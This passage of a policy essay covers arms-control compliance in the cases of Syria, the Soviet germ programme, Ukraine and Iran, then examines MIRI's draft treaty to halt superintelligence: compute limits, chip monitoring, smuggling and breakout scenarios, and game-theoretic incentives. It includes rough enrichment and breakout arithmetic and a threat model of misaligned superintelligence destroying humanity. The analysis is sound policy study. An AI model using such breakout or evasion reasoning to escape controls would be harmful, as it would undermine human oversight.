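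Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under threat. In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States prepared to bomb Syria. Russia then helped broker a deal under which Syria joined the convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The last of these left the country in June 2014, during the civil war. Removing them required both the threat of force and the inspectors, because bombs can't safely destroy stores of sarin, and Syria had refused to join for years when nobody was threatening it.

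But Syria hadn't declared everything. OPCW investigators later found that government forces had dropped chlorine on several towns, and a joint investigation with the United Nations held the government responsible for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun that killed more than 80 people in April 2017. Syria and Russia denied this. The United States responded to the attack by firing 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian airbase, and a year later struck again with Britain and France after an attack on Douma. Russia used its veto to end the joint investigation in November 2017, the kind of protection for violators that Baruch had wanted to remove.

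Syria resembles the case Schell feared in 1982, in which a government that is losing a war turns to a banned weapon. The Syrian government was losing ground in 2014 and 2015, when it carried out many of its chlorine attacks. It didn't need to rebuild anything to do so, since chlorine is a common industrial chemical. The threat of a large American attack had made it hand over most of its stockpile, but didn't make it give up gas altogether while it was fighting to survive.

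### The germ warfare treaty that the Soviet Union broke

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspection system. A party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. At about the time it joined, the Soviet Union set up a secret organisation called Biopreparat, and its germ weapons programme grew to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments understood the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

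The Soviet Union cheated on the biological weapons treaty even though germs, like gas, had doubtful value on a battlefield and it already had a nuclear deterrent. The most obvious difference from the chemical treaty is that the biological one had no inspections. Inspections might also have reassured Soviet officials that the United States was complying. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons organisation Biopreparat, has said that he believed the United States was running a secret programme of its own until he toured American sites in 1991. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, but without inspections the United States had no good way to prove it.

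Negotiators later tried to add inspections, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. American officials argued that the inspections wouldn't catch cheats and would expose biodefence and drug company secrets. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, they thought the draft failed both requirements. Germ weapons are hard to inspect for because a small laboratory can grow germs with ordinary equipment, so inspectors would have to look closely at a great many places.

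### Would states have done it anyway?

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, warn against taking comfort from high rates of compliance. They compare states to a school orchestra that rehearses less but may still make few mistakes if it switches to easier music. States likewise mostly choose to sign treaties that demand little. Downs and colleagues therefore judge a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

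They illustrate the problem with two countries that each charge tariffs of 100%. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. In their example, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to protect a cut of 5%, but even permanent retaliation can't protect a cut of more than about 37%. If arms treaties work the same way, the ease of enforcing shallow ones is little evidence that deep ones can be enforced.

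Some of the record supports the view that arms treaties mostly require what the parties would have done anyway. The SALT II agreement of 1979 would have allowed total nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. When New START took effect in 2011, Russia declared 1,537 deployed warheads, already under the limit of 1,550. The chemical convention required the United States to destroy weapons that Congress had already ordered destroyed. The Biological Weapons Convention required little of the United States, which had ended its programme, but much more of the Soviet Union, which wanted one and cheated.

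Downs and colleagues also point to the interwar naval treaties, which Coe and Vaynman count as a success. Japan's cruiser *Atago* was 20% heavier than announced, and the United States missed most of Japan's violations. The most striking example Downs and colleagues give, the battleship *Yamato*, is a poor one because Japan began building it in 1937, after the limits had expired. The two accounts are compatible. Spies could count ships but couldn't weigh them, so the limits prevented large violations but not small ones.

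The INF Treaty is the hardest case for Downs and colleagues, since the Soviet Union destroyed more than 1,800 missiles that it had recently built at great expense. They accept that some deep agreements have little enforcement, but doubt that this was one, because the Soviet political system was changing so much that nobody can say what the country would have done without a treaty. That doubt is reasonable, but the same argument could be used to dismiss almost any deep treaty that states kept. Even if Gorbachev would have scrapped the missiles anyway, he is very unlikely to have let American inspectors live next to a missile factory without the treaty, and the United States might have kept its own missiles.

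*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) takes the opposing view and gives reasons to expect that states will usually comply with treaties. Chayes and Chayes don't claim to have measured compliance, and they doubt that anyone could. They ask, for example, how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They argue that governments lack the time to keep recalculating whether each treaty still serves their interests, and that officials follow established rules by habit. Negotiation also forces a government to work out its interests, and can change them. On this view, a treaty that suits its parties is a sign of good negotiation. They think sanctions cost too much and work too rarely to explain most compliance.

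Habit may help explain why Russia said it would keep to New START's limits after suspending its participation, but Russia also had little use for more warheads, which would help explain it too. Biopreparat is a problem for Chayes and Chayes's account because it also had rules, budgets and careers, and its officials were following its routines when they violated the Biological Weapons Convention. The account works best for treaties that a government's own agencies know about and helped to write, and much less well where a few leaders can bypass those agencies to build a secret programme.

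Treaties can be enforced without formal penalties, and Downs and colleagues don't claim otherwise. None of the American-Soviet missile treaties contained such penalties, but each side could resume building if the other cheated. That threat depended on the factories, stored warheads and trained staff that both had kept.

The end of New START will test some of these claims. Wolfsthal (2020) writes in *Why Arms Control?* that verified treaties arguably kept the arms race from getting worse. If he is right about New START, at least one side would now be expected to exceed the treaty's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. If neither does, that would suggest the treaty was shallow by the end, although each side might also hold back for fear of provoking the other. Outsiders may struggle to tell whether either side has exceeded the limit, because the treaty's inspections and data exchanges have ended.

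## Ukraine and Iran: agreements in which one side gave up more than the others

Each party to the American-Soviet missile treaties could start building again if the other cheated. Ukraine in 1994 and Iran in 2015 made less equal agreements. Ukraine handed over the nuclear weapons on its soil, and Iran dismantled much of its capacity to make them. The stronger states they dealt with kept their own arsenals and offered money, trade and promises in return. Ukraine kept its agreement, and in 2014 Russia seized part of its territory. Iran stayed within the deal's main limits until a year after the United States withdrew, and Israel and the United States later bombed Iran.

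### What Ukraine held in 1991

When the Soviet Union broke up, it left more than 4,500 nuclear weapons in Ukraine, the third-largest arsenal in the world. By May 1992 the short-range weapons had gone to Russia, leaving about 1,900 long-range warheads, 176 intercontinental missiles and 44 heavy bombers. In *The Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal*, Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues (2025) debate how far Ukraine controlled these weapons, starting from a book by the historian Mariana Budjeryn, who replies to them.

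Ukraine couldn't launch the missiles, because only the Russian president had the briefcase and the code that unlocked the launch system. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, asked his specialists for a "blocking button" that would let him stop a launch, but they couldn't make one. Instead, he and the general in command of the missiles shared a spoken code, and the general was not to carry out an order from Moscow without it. Kravchuk could probably have prevented a launch, as long as the general stayed loyal to him.

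Ukraine's armed forces took physical custody of the central warhead stores in 1992. Budjeryn had written that Moscow still ran them, but she accepted a correction from Steven Pifer, who worked on the negotiations as an American diplomat. Ukraine also had much of the industry a nuclear power needs. Its design bureaus and factories had produced 70% of the Soviet Union's land-based strategic missiles. But it had no plant to enrich uranium or extract plutonium, and its economy was shrinking too fast to pay for one, so it couldn't have replaced the warheads as they aged.

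### The price and the promise

In January 1994 Ukraine, Russia and the United States agreed that Ukraine would send the warheads to Russia, which would return the value of their uranium as fuel for Ukrainian power stations. The United States would pay for destroying the missiles, silos and bombers. The last warheads left in June 1996. By the end of 2001 Ukraine had also got rid of the missiles and bombers, trading some to Russia for debt relief.

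Governments could exchange fuel and warheads within a few years, but Ukraine also wanted security, which the others could only promise. On 5 December 1994 the leaders of Russia, Britain, the United States and Ukraine signed the *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994), known as the Budapest Memorandum. The three nuclear powers made these commitments:

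- to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders;
- not to threaten or use force against it, except in self-defence or as the United Nations Charter allows;
- not to use economic pressure to subordinate it to their own interests;
- not to use nuclear weapons against it, unless it attacked them or their allies alongside a nuclear-armed state;
- to seek immediate action by the Security Council if it suffered aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used";
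- to consult if anyone raised a question about these commitments.

The memorandum does not oblige anyone to defend Ukraine. An assurance, as American diplomats meant the term, is mostly a promise about one's own conduct, while a defence guarantee is a promise to help against somebody else. NATO members, for example, have promised to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all, though each may choose what action to take. The Russian and Ukrainian texts of the memorandum use their word for "guarantees" in the title and are as valid as the English text, but the clauses have the same meaning in all three languages. The promise to go to the Security Council covered only nuclear aggression, and Russia had a veto there.

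In early 2014 Russian troops seized Crimea, and Russian forces stirred up fighting in the eastern region of Donbas. In February 2022 Russia launched a full invasion. The actions in 2014 and the invasion in 2022 clearly broke the promises about borders and force. In March 2014 President Putin suggested that the revolution in Kyiv had created a new state, and that Russia had signed nothing with it. The memorandum named nobody to judge such a claim. Britain and the United States met Ukraine's foreign minister in March 2014 for the promised consultations, but Russia's minister did not attend.

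Inspectors would have made no difference here, because Russia acted openly. The problem was enforcement, as it is with any great power. Western governments imposed sanctions and later sent large amounts of weapons, but they sent no troops to fight. In Pifer and colleagues' forum, the Ukrainian scholar Polina Sinovets attributes this largely to fear of nuclear escalation. Russia's nuclear arsenal thus protected it from the states best able to punish it, and Ukraine no longer had nuclear weapons of its own.

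### Did disarmament cost Ukraine its protection?

Many people have concluded that Ukraine made a terrible mistake by giving up its nuclear arsenal. The Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media takes this view in the title of *A Timeline of How Ukraine Gave Up Its Nuclear Arsenal for Peace*, which adds that the country got Russia's war instead. The Washington Times (2023), in an article on Budjeryn's book, mentions the opposing view that Ukraine never had independent operational control of the weapons, so it gave up only a potential deterrent.

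The second reading is right about the early 1990s. Ukraine would have had to replace the launch controls, build a nuclear fuel industry and pay for both during an economic collapse. It would also have had to survive any Russian attack meant to stop it. When Kravchuk suspended the transfer of short-range weapons in early 1992, Russian officials warned that the weapons still in Ukraine "may be destroyed at their current locations". Powell describes this danger, in which a state about to become much stronger gives its rival a reason to attack first.

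The argument about control doesn't rule out the first reading, though. Ukraine had missile engineers, warheads in its own stores and the highly enriched uranium inside them. Yurii Kostenko, who led the pro-nuclear group in parliament, thought that Ukraine's territory was safer with weapons it couldn't fire than with none. Moscow might have hesitated in 2014 if Ukraine had kept some of this material, but that assumes twenty years of pressure from Washington and Moscow would have left the rest of Ukraine's position unchanged. Pifer thinks that if Ukraine had tried to keep the weapons, it would have lost close ties with the United States, NATO and Europe, along with large amounts of aid and cheap credit. Budjeryn writes that such a Ukraine "would not be the same country it is today but with nuclear weapons".

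Ukrainian leaders did not knowingly give up their defence against an invasion. Budjeryn found no widespread fear in Kyiv at the time that Russia would start a major war, and the loudest advocate of keeping the nuclear weapons seemed more interested in deterring the United States. Pifer says the outcome could well have been different if Ukrainian leaders had foreseen Russia's 2022 invasion.

Ukraine kept its army, which the agreement didn't cover. In 2022 that army, with foreign weapons and intelligence, stopped the Russian advance on Kyiv. If Ukraine had also given up its army, as Schell wanted countries to do in 1982, it would have had only the promise to rely on, though Schell would have disarmed Russia too.

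### What Iran gave up in 2015

In July 2015, Iran agreed to limit its nuclear program in a deal with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction. Centrifuges enrich uranium by raising that share, usually to 3 to 5% for power stations and about 90% for bombs. The deal limited how far Iran could enrich uranium, how much enriched uranium it could store and how many centrifuges it could run.

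| | Before the deal | Under the deal | Length of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | nearly 20% until early 2014 | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Stock of low-enriched uranium | about 10,000 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Centrifuges installed | about 19,000 | 6,104, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium | 10 years |

American officials estimated that under these limits Iran would need about a year to make enough enriched uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months. The estimate did not include the additional time needed to turn the uranium into a working weapon.

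The deal lengthened the time Iran would have needed to enrich enough uranium for a bomb. Enrichment is measured in separative work units. If a bomb needs 28 kg of uranium at 90%, and Iran started with plenty of low-enriched uranium, it would have needed about 1,500 units, because nearly three quarters of the work is in getting from natural uranium to 3.67%. Before the deal Iran was running about 10,000 old centrifuges, each able to do about 0.9 units a year, so by a rough calculation it could have done the work in two months.

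Under the deal, Iran could hold only about a quarter of the low-enriched uranium it needed for one bomb, so it would have had to start mostly from natural uranium. This would have raised the enrichment work required to about 4,500 separative work units. With 5,060 centrifuges, that would have taken almost exactly a year. Cutting the number of centrifuges alone would have increased the time needed to enrich enough uranium for a bomb from two months to only about four, so the stockpile limit accounts for most of the gain.

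Iran accepted a ban on a weapon it said it didn't want and gave up much of its rebuilding capacity. It kept its scientists, a working enrichment plant, its missiles and its army. The other parties lifted sanctions and accepted some duties, such as civil nuclear cooperation, but none of them had to limit its own weapons.

Verification was unusually thorough. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, had regular access to the enrichment plants and used cameras and seals between visits. They also monitored the uranium mines and the workshops that made centrifuge parts, so a secret plant would have needed secret supplies of uranium and centrifuge parts. If Iran had tried to build a bomb quickly at its known plants, inspectors would probably have noticed within days, leaving about eleven months to respond.

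The 2015 deal also had an unusual way of restoring sanctions. If a party complained to the Security Council that Iran was in serious breach, the old United Nations sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote and so restore the sanctions. Baruch had wanted to abolish the veto for atomic violations, but the 2015 deal kept it and set up the vote so that Russia or China couldn't use it to shield Iran.

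### The party that left first

The IAEA reported repeatedly that Iran was keeping to the limits on enrichment, stockpile and centrifuges. In the early years, Iran twice went slightly over its allowance of heavy water, which some reactors use, but corrected the excess.

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. He objected that its main limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles or the armed groups Iran supported abroad. The first objection makes some sense in Powell's model. Iran would have grown richer through trade and then, from 2026 onwards, regained the right to build up its centrifuges, so its rivals could expect to face a stronger Iran later. But leaving the deal made that danger come sooner. Nobody had signed the deal, and the American government regarded it as a political commitment, so the deal lacked even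 the withdrawal rules of a normal treaty. Iran said that the United States had breached the Security Council resolution endorsing the deal.

Iran waited a year for the European parties to make up its losses. It began exceeding the limits in July 2019, started enriching uranium to 20% in January 2021 and reached 60% that April. It also reduced inspectors' access and later removed some of their cameras. By 2024 American officials estimated that it could produce enough material for one bomb in a week or two. Both sides could take back what they had given, but the United States could do so much faster. American sanctions cut deeply into Iran's oil income within months, while Iran's response took almost three years to become alarming.

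The IAEA's board found on 12 June 2025 that Iran was breaking its basic safeguards agreement, according to the text of an agency report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak. Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material at several undeclared locations. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) reports that the agency and Western governments believe Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003. Iran has always denied seeking a bomb, but enriching uranium to 60% made little sense for power stations.

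### What the bombs reached

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after that finding. The United States struck three of them on 22 June. The attacks probably destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants then known to be operating, according to Newsmax's *IAEA Report* (2026), which republished a Reuters story.

The uranium seems to have survived the attack better than the plants did. Beforehand, Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's measure if enriched further. Iran had stored much of it in tunnels at Isfahan that appear to have survived, and in February 2026 the agency and Western powers believed most of it was intact. Uranium at 60% is far more useful to a bomb-maker than anything the deal allowed. On the assumptions used above, enriching one bomb's worth from 60% to 90% takes about 65 units of work instead of 4,500,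 so a small hidden plant would be enough.

One candidate for such a plant is a fourth enrichment site at Isfahan, which Iran declared shortly before the war. Inspectors were due to visit it on the day Israel attacked, and they have never seen it. In November 2026 the IAEA again reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnels, and Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) infers that the agency fears Iran is moving some of its stock towards the new site. But The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* notes that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said in June 2026 that there was a "widespread impression" that the stock hadn't moved. Nobody outside Iran knows whether the plant works or whether the bombing damaged it.

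Bombing has less effect on knowledge. Israel killed a number of Iranian nuclear scientists, which must have deprived the programme of some experience, but Iran had been training people and building centrifuges for decades. Earlier attacks on reactors had different results. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger, secret effort to enrich uranium, which became known only after its defeat in 1991. Syria didn't rebuild the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007. Iraq had more money and experts than Syria, and Iran resembles Iraq in that respect.

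The greatest loss was information. Before June 2025, inspectors were in Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. IAEA guidelines call for checking highly enriched uranium every month, but by November 2026 the agency hadn't checked Iran's for about 17 months. It also couldn't locate another 8,599.6 kg of uranium enriched to lower levels.

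Bombing therefore lengthened the time Iran needs to make material for a bomb, but it may have lengthened the time outsiders need to detect the work by more. In 2024 Iran needed perhaps two weeks to make the material, and inspectors might have noticed in three days, which left eleven days to respond. Suppose that after the strikes Iran needs six months, about twelve times as long, to finish a small plant and enrich part of its stock. If outsiders take eight months to find the plant, they learn of it two months after Iran has the material.

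Supporters of the strikes can reasonably reply that large enrichment plants are hard to hide from satellites, and that Iran knows Israel or the United States will probably bomb any it rebuilds. Grossi said in October 2026 that he had seen no sign of Iran trying to repair the damaged sites, the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reports, and no public evidence shows that Iran has built a bomb. The threat of further bombing may therefore be enforcing a rough ban on large, visible plants. The threat is much weaker against a small plant under a mountain, because attacking one would require the kind of information that inspectors used to provide.

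### Why the inspectors haven't returned

In July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. In late August Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of United Nations sanctions. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for bringing inspectors back to every declared site, including the damaged ones, but the sanctions came back into force at the end of that month. Russia and China called the step invalid and refused to recognise the sanctions, so a procedure that no permanent member could veto restored them on paper without making every great power apply them. Iranian officials said that the return of sanctions had voided the Cairo agreement, according to a second article in Tabnak, and Iran formally ended it on 20 November.

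Iran still let inspectors into most of the undamaged sites at least once before the next war. But in February 2026 it told the agency that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" while it faced threats and attacks. On 28 February, two days after a round of nuclear talks in Geneva, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Their first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and later ones hit nuclear sites. Since then Iran has admitted inspectors only to its power station at Bushehr.

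In September 2026, 130 Iranian lawmakers called for the country to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it joined in 1970. *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT*, in the Tehran Times, reports their argument that accepting maximum supervision brought Iran no security and became a tool for choosing targets. Military action had followed critical IAEA findings twice in under a year. This doesn't prove that inspectors supplied targets, and their reports also gave other governments their best evidence that Iran wasn't hiding a bomb programme at its declared sites. But Iran's fear fits Coe and Vaynman's model, in which a deal fails when inspections make attacking too attractive. To count the uranium at Isfahan, inspectors would have to find out where it was, and after two rounds of bombing, Iran can reasonably assume that somebody would use that information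 to choose targets.

The commitment problem now applies to both sides. Iran's deputy foreign minister said in November that inspectors couldn't enter the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's other conditions were met. A U.S. promise to end the war permanently would be hard to believe, since the United States left one deal while Iran was complying and later attacked during negotiations. Washington wants Iran to surrender its highly enriched uranium, but Iran would lose its main bargaining asset by doing so. Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?* reports that Iran said in October it was considering a Russian offer to take custody of the material. Handing it over would be easier to reverse than destroying it, if Iran trusted Russia to give it back.

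Iran remained in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, although its parliament had put withdrawal on the agenda. A party must give three months' notice to leave. That was a meaningful delay when Iran needed a year to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, but with a small working plant it might be able to do so before the notice period ended.

The fighting died down with a ceasefire in April 2026. The Arms Control Association dates the war's end to a memorandum the two sides agreed in June, but The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) says the memorandum soon broke down over the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about a fifth of the world's oil before Iran closed it. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps'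 towards inspections* reports that by 13 November the agency could no longer conclude that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. This reflects missing information and doesn't mean that Iran has diverted any.

President Trump had declared the day before that the United States didn't need a deal. Fakti's *Trump Awaits Steps from Iran to End the War* reports that in early December the American navy was still blockading Iranian shipping, and that Trump said he was waiting for Iran to act and could resume the attack at short notice. Two bombing campaigns and a blockade had left the United States knowing less about Iran's uranium than it had known in 2018 through an agreement Iran was keeping.

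### If everyone had given up the same thing

In the simple game, cheating was worth 5 if it succeeded and 1 if the victim found out in time and restarted its own programme. Ukraine had no programme to restart, so only its army and other governments' sanctions and weapons could restrain Russia. If Russia expected losses of 1 from these, breaking its promise was worth 4, more than the 3 it got by keeping it. If it had expected losses of 3, attacking would have been worth only 2. Russia probably underestimated its losses in 2022, but the memorandum had given it little reason to expect heavy ones.

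Both cases clearly show that a weaker party can't rely on compliance to keep it safe. They are poor evidence about bans that bind all parties equally, where each can respond to a violation by doing the same thing. Russia never agreed to limit its own weapons in return for Ukraine giving up its weapons, and the United States didn't accept limits on its own enrichment in return for limits on Iran's. Neither case shows whether Russia or the United States would have kept such a promise, or whether the threat of a matching violation would have deterred them.

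An agreement with equal terms can still leave one side stronger. If Russia and Ukraine had both scrapped all their nuclear weapons in 1994, Russia would still have had the larger army in 2022, but it couldn't have threatened nuclear war to keep NATO troops out. Budjeryn argues that without Russian nuclear weapons the war would have been very different and would probably not have begun. If she is right, Ukraine was hurt more by Russia keeping its nuclear weapons than by giving up its own.

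## A draft treaty to halt superintelligence: removing the means and enforcing the ban

Ukraine and Iran accepted limits that the states they dealt with did not. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, would follow the same rules under a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the two countries lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, which could take decades.

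The draft treaty's writers doubt that developers will solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend, before someone builds a superintelligence. They think a misaligned superintelligence would plausibly wipe out humanity. Their draft has fifteen articles with commentary, and they describe most of its numbers as guesses that would need further study.

### Limits on training and research

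The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that, and developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. Most of the training rules therefore limit the amount of calculation, which they count in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
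- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the training, which may use only methods on an approved list.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal, apart from possible exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.
- Further training of a finished model, including any model older than the agreement, is illegal above 10²³ FLOP.

These limits are low. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Companies could keep running those models but couldn't train larger ones.

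Limits on training alone wouldn't work for long, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls to a third each year. If that continued for five years, 16 chips could do work that takes about 3,900 chips today (16 × 3⁵).

The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, more efficient AI chips and new ways to make them. An international technical body would decide which of this research to supervise and which to ban, and countries could not fund, publish or teach the banned research. Research on narrow uses such as drug discovery would continue. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they see no other way to stop AI from improving.

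### Where the chips would go

Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Owners would keep their property. A large data centre could stay where it is, but a university might have to move its chips into a bigger one and use them remotely.

Countries would have 120 days to find and register every such cluster. Scher and colleagues give a slower timetable in an appendix. Clusters of more than 10,000 chips would be under monitoring on the first day, those of more than 1,000 by day 10, those of more than 100 by day 100, and the smallest within two years. The delay probably matters little for the smallest clusters, since 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP.

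Monitors would also track new chips from the factory to a declared site, and the coalition's governing council could cap yearly production so that nobody stockpiles chips for a later breakout. Owners could run existing models on their chips as long as inspectors could distinguish this from illegal training, and would otherwise have to switch the chips off.

### What the parties would give up

| | Given up | Kept |
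|---|---|---|
| Banned capability | superintelligence, which nobody has yet, and large training runs | existing AI models |
| Rebuilding capacity | unmonitored clusters, some research, unlimited chip production | chips, chip factories and researchers, mostly on home territory |
| Other armed force | nothing | armies, cyber forces and nuclear weapons |
| Sovereign rights | the right to retaliate against permitted strikes on AI sites | the right to withdraw, at the cost of the chips |

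Schell argued in 1982 that decisions couldn't bind states that kept their armies. The MIRI draft depends on those armies, because force is its last resort against a violator. In Schell's 1984 plan, the victim of cheating could restore the balance by building the banned weapon too. That doesn't work if a superintelligence would kill everyone, including its builder, because a second project would only add another chance of disaster. The victim has to stop the violator instead, and the chips that both sides kept help the violator more.

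This is a strong reason to destroy the chips, which Scher and colleagues consider. They estimate that a country without AI chips or a supply chain for them might take a decade or more to build what it needed, giving others plenty of time to intervene. Their draft treaty keeps the chips because existing AI is useful, and because they are optimistic that strong verification and the will to enforce the agreement would stop "rogue states". That leaves open whether verification and the will to enforce would also stop the United States or China.

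### A small country outside the agreement

MIRI argues that a halt can work without every country joining, provided that the coalition controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and cloud access. Coalition members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to a small non-member that wanted to build a superintelligence. The non-member could rent computing power in member countries, but inspectors would monitor how it used those chips.

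The country smuggles in 2,000 H100s instead. The chips draw about 1.4 megawatts, which satellites could easily miss. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find clusters of about 10,000 chips but are unsure whether they can find clusters of 1,000. If a superintelligence took 10²⁷ FLOP to train, a figure used purely for illustration, the smuggled chips would need about 16 years. But if training methods kept improving at the old rate for another five years, the same chips could do it in 24 days. The coalition therefore relies heavily on its research ban, which this country never accepted.

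If an informer reveals the site, the coalition can ask for an explanation and an inspection, although a non-member has not agreed to either. It can then impose trade restrictions and economic sanctions, freeze assets, refuse visas and appeal to the United Nations Security Council. If these measures fail, or if there is no time for them, the draft allows any member to take "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage, seizing the chips and military strikes on the hardware. The member must explain its action publicly, limit harm to civilians where practical and stop once the threat is over. It may not use the action to annex territory or change a regime.

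These steps would probably work against a small country if the coalition found the site in time. Scher and colleagues cite two precedents, Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges in about 2010, and the bombing of Iran in June 2025. They say that precedents show a measure is feasible, not that it will be effective. Iran is a good example, since the bombing left inspectors unable to account for its uranium. Two thousand chips would fit in a few lorries, so a country that expected an attack could move them. A second bombing campaign against Iran went well beyond the draft's limits, since its first strikes killed the country's supreme leader.

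### A leading power that seizes its own chips

Under the draft, a party may withdraw with twelve months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. During that year it must hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines or make them permanently unusable. It can still face Protective Actions after it leaves. A government that found the rules too expensive might accept these terms, but one that meant to build a superintelligence would probably keep its chips and give no notice.

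Suppose that, ten years into the ban, an American president decides the danger was exaggerated and expels the inspectors from data centres that hold a million H100s in total. Those chips could pass the legal limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than twenty minutes, reach 10²⁷ in about 12 days and reach 10²⁸ in about four months. The government might also need an unknown amount of time to develop better methods.

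China would find out almost at once, because its inspectors would have to leave. It could complain, and the United States would have five days to explain itself. The coalition's Executive Council could then demand the chips or call for sanctions. But the council starts with only two members, the United States and China, and both must agree to its decisions, so each would have the kind of veto that Baruch tried to remove in 1946.

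China could still act alone, because the council reviews Protective Actions only afterwards. Sanctions might take months to hurt, and sabotage might cause a delay of a few weeks. A military strike would mean attacking data centres in a country with thousands of nuclear warheads. Under the draft, parties promise not to retaliate against a Protective Action that stays within the rules. Hobbes thought a promise not to resist force was always void, and a president who had just broken the rest of the agreement would be unlikely to keep this promise.

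China's decision would depend on how dangerous its leaders thought the American project was. If they gave it a 90% chance of killing everyone, they would have little to lose by attacking, and an American president who knew this might never expel the inspectors. If they put that chance at 10% and thought a strike had a 30% chance of starting a nuclear war, they would probably hold back.

Scher and colleagues mention stronger barriers, such as installing switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's chips, or moving key equipment to third countries where others could confiscate it. They left these out in favour of what they call minimal deterrence. Under the draft, nothing physical would stop the United States or China from seizing the chips on its own soil.

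To uncover secret violations, any party may request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, and the site must open within 24 hours of the council's order. Scher and colleagues modelled this on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but their draft, unlike the convention, requires the council to approve an inspection unanimously, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory. The other side would then have to rely on its spies, whistle-blowers and the suspicion that a refusal would create.

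Armies could also change who has the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and China claims Taiwan as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without formally joining the treaty, as it already does for nuclear material. But if China captured the factories, or someone destroyed them to prevent their capture, the two powers' capacity to rebuild could change even if no one had trained an illegal model.

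### Is fear of extinction enough?

Supporters of a halt respond to most of these problems by arguing that a government that understood the danger wouldn't want to break the ban. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who called for a halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, make this argument in the book's "Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?". They think racing to build a superintelligence is a race to suicide, so leaders who understood this would keep the treaty and help enforce it out of fear for their own lives. In 1982, Schell placed a similar hope in the fear of nuclear weapons.

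The simple game shows how much fear this requires. A ban that both states keep is worth 3 to each. A superintelligence that stays under control is worth 5 to the state that builds it first and 0 to the other. Suppose that any superintelligence has a probability *d* of killing everyone, and that each state values that outcome at −100. If its rival is sure to comply, a state that breaks the ban can expect 5(1 − *d*) − 100*d*. That is worse than 3 whenever *d* is above about 2%, so a modest fear is enough to make both states comply.

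A state that expects its rival to cheat faces the danger whatever it does. If *d* is 10%, waiting for the rival's superintelligence is worth −10, while building one first is worth −5.5, which is bad but still better. Suppose that a state that races is certain to finish first and can then stop its rival from building. If *d* is 10%, the state does better by racing once it thinks its rival is more than 65% likely to build. If *d* is 50%, that threshold rises to 95%. Unless death is certain, racing is the better choice for a state that is confident enough that its rival will build.

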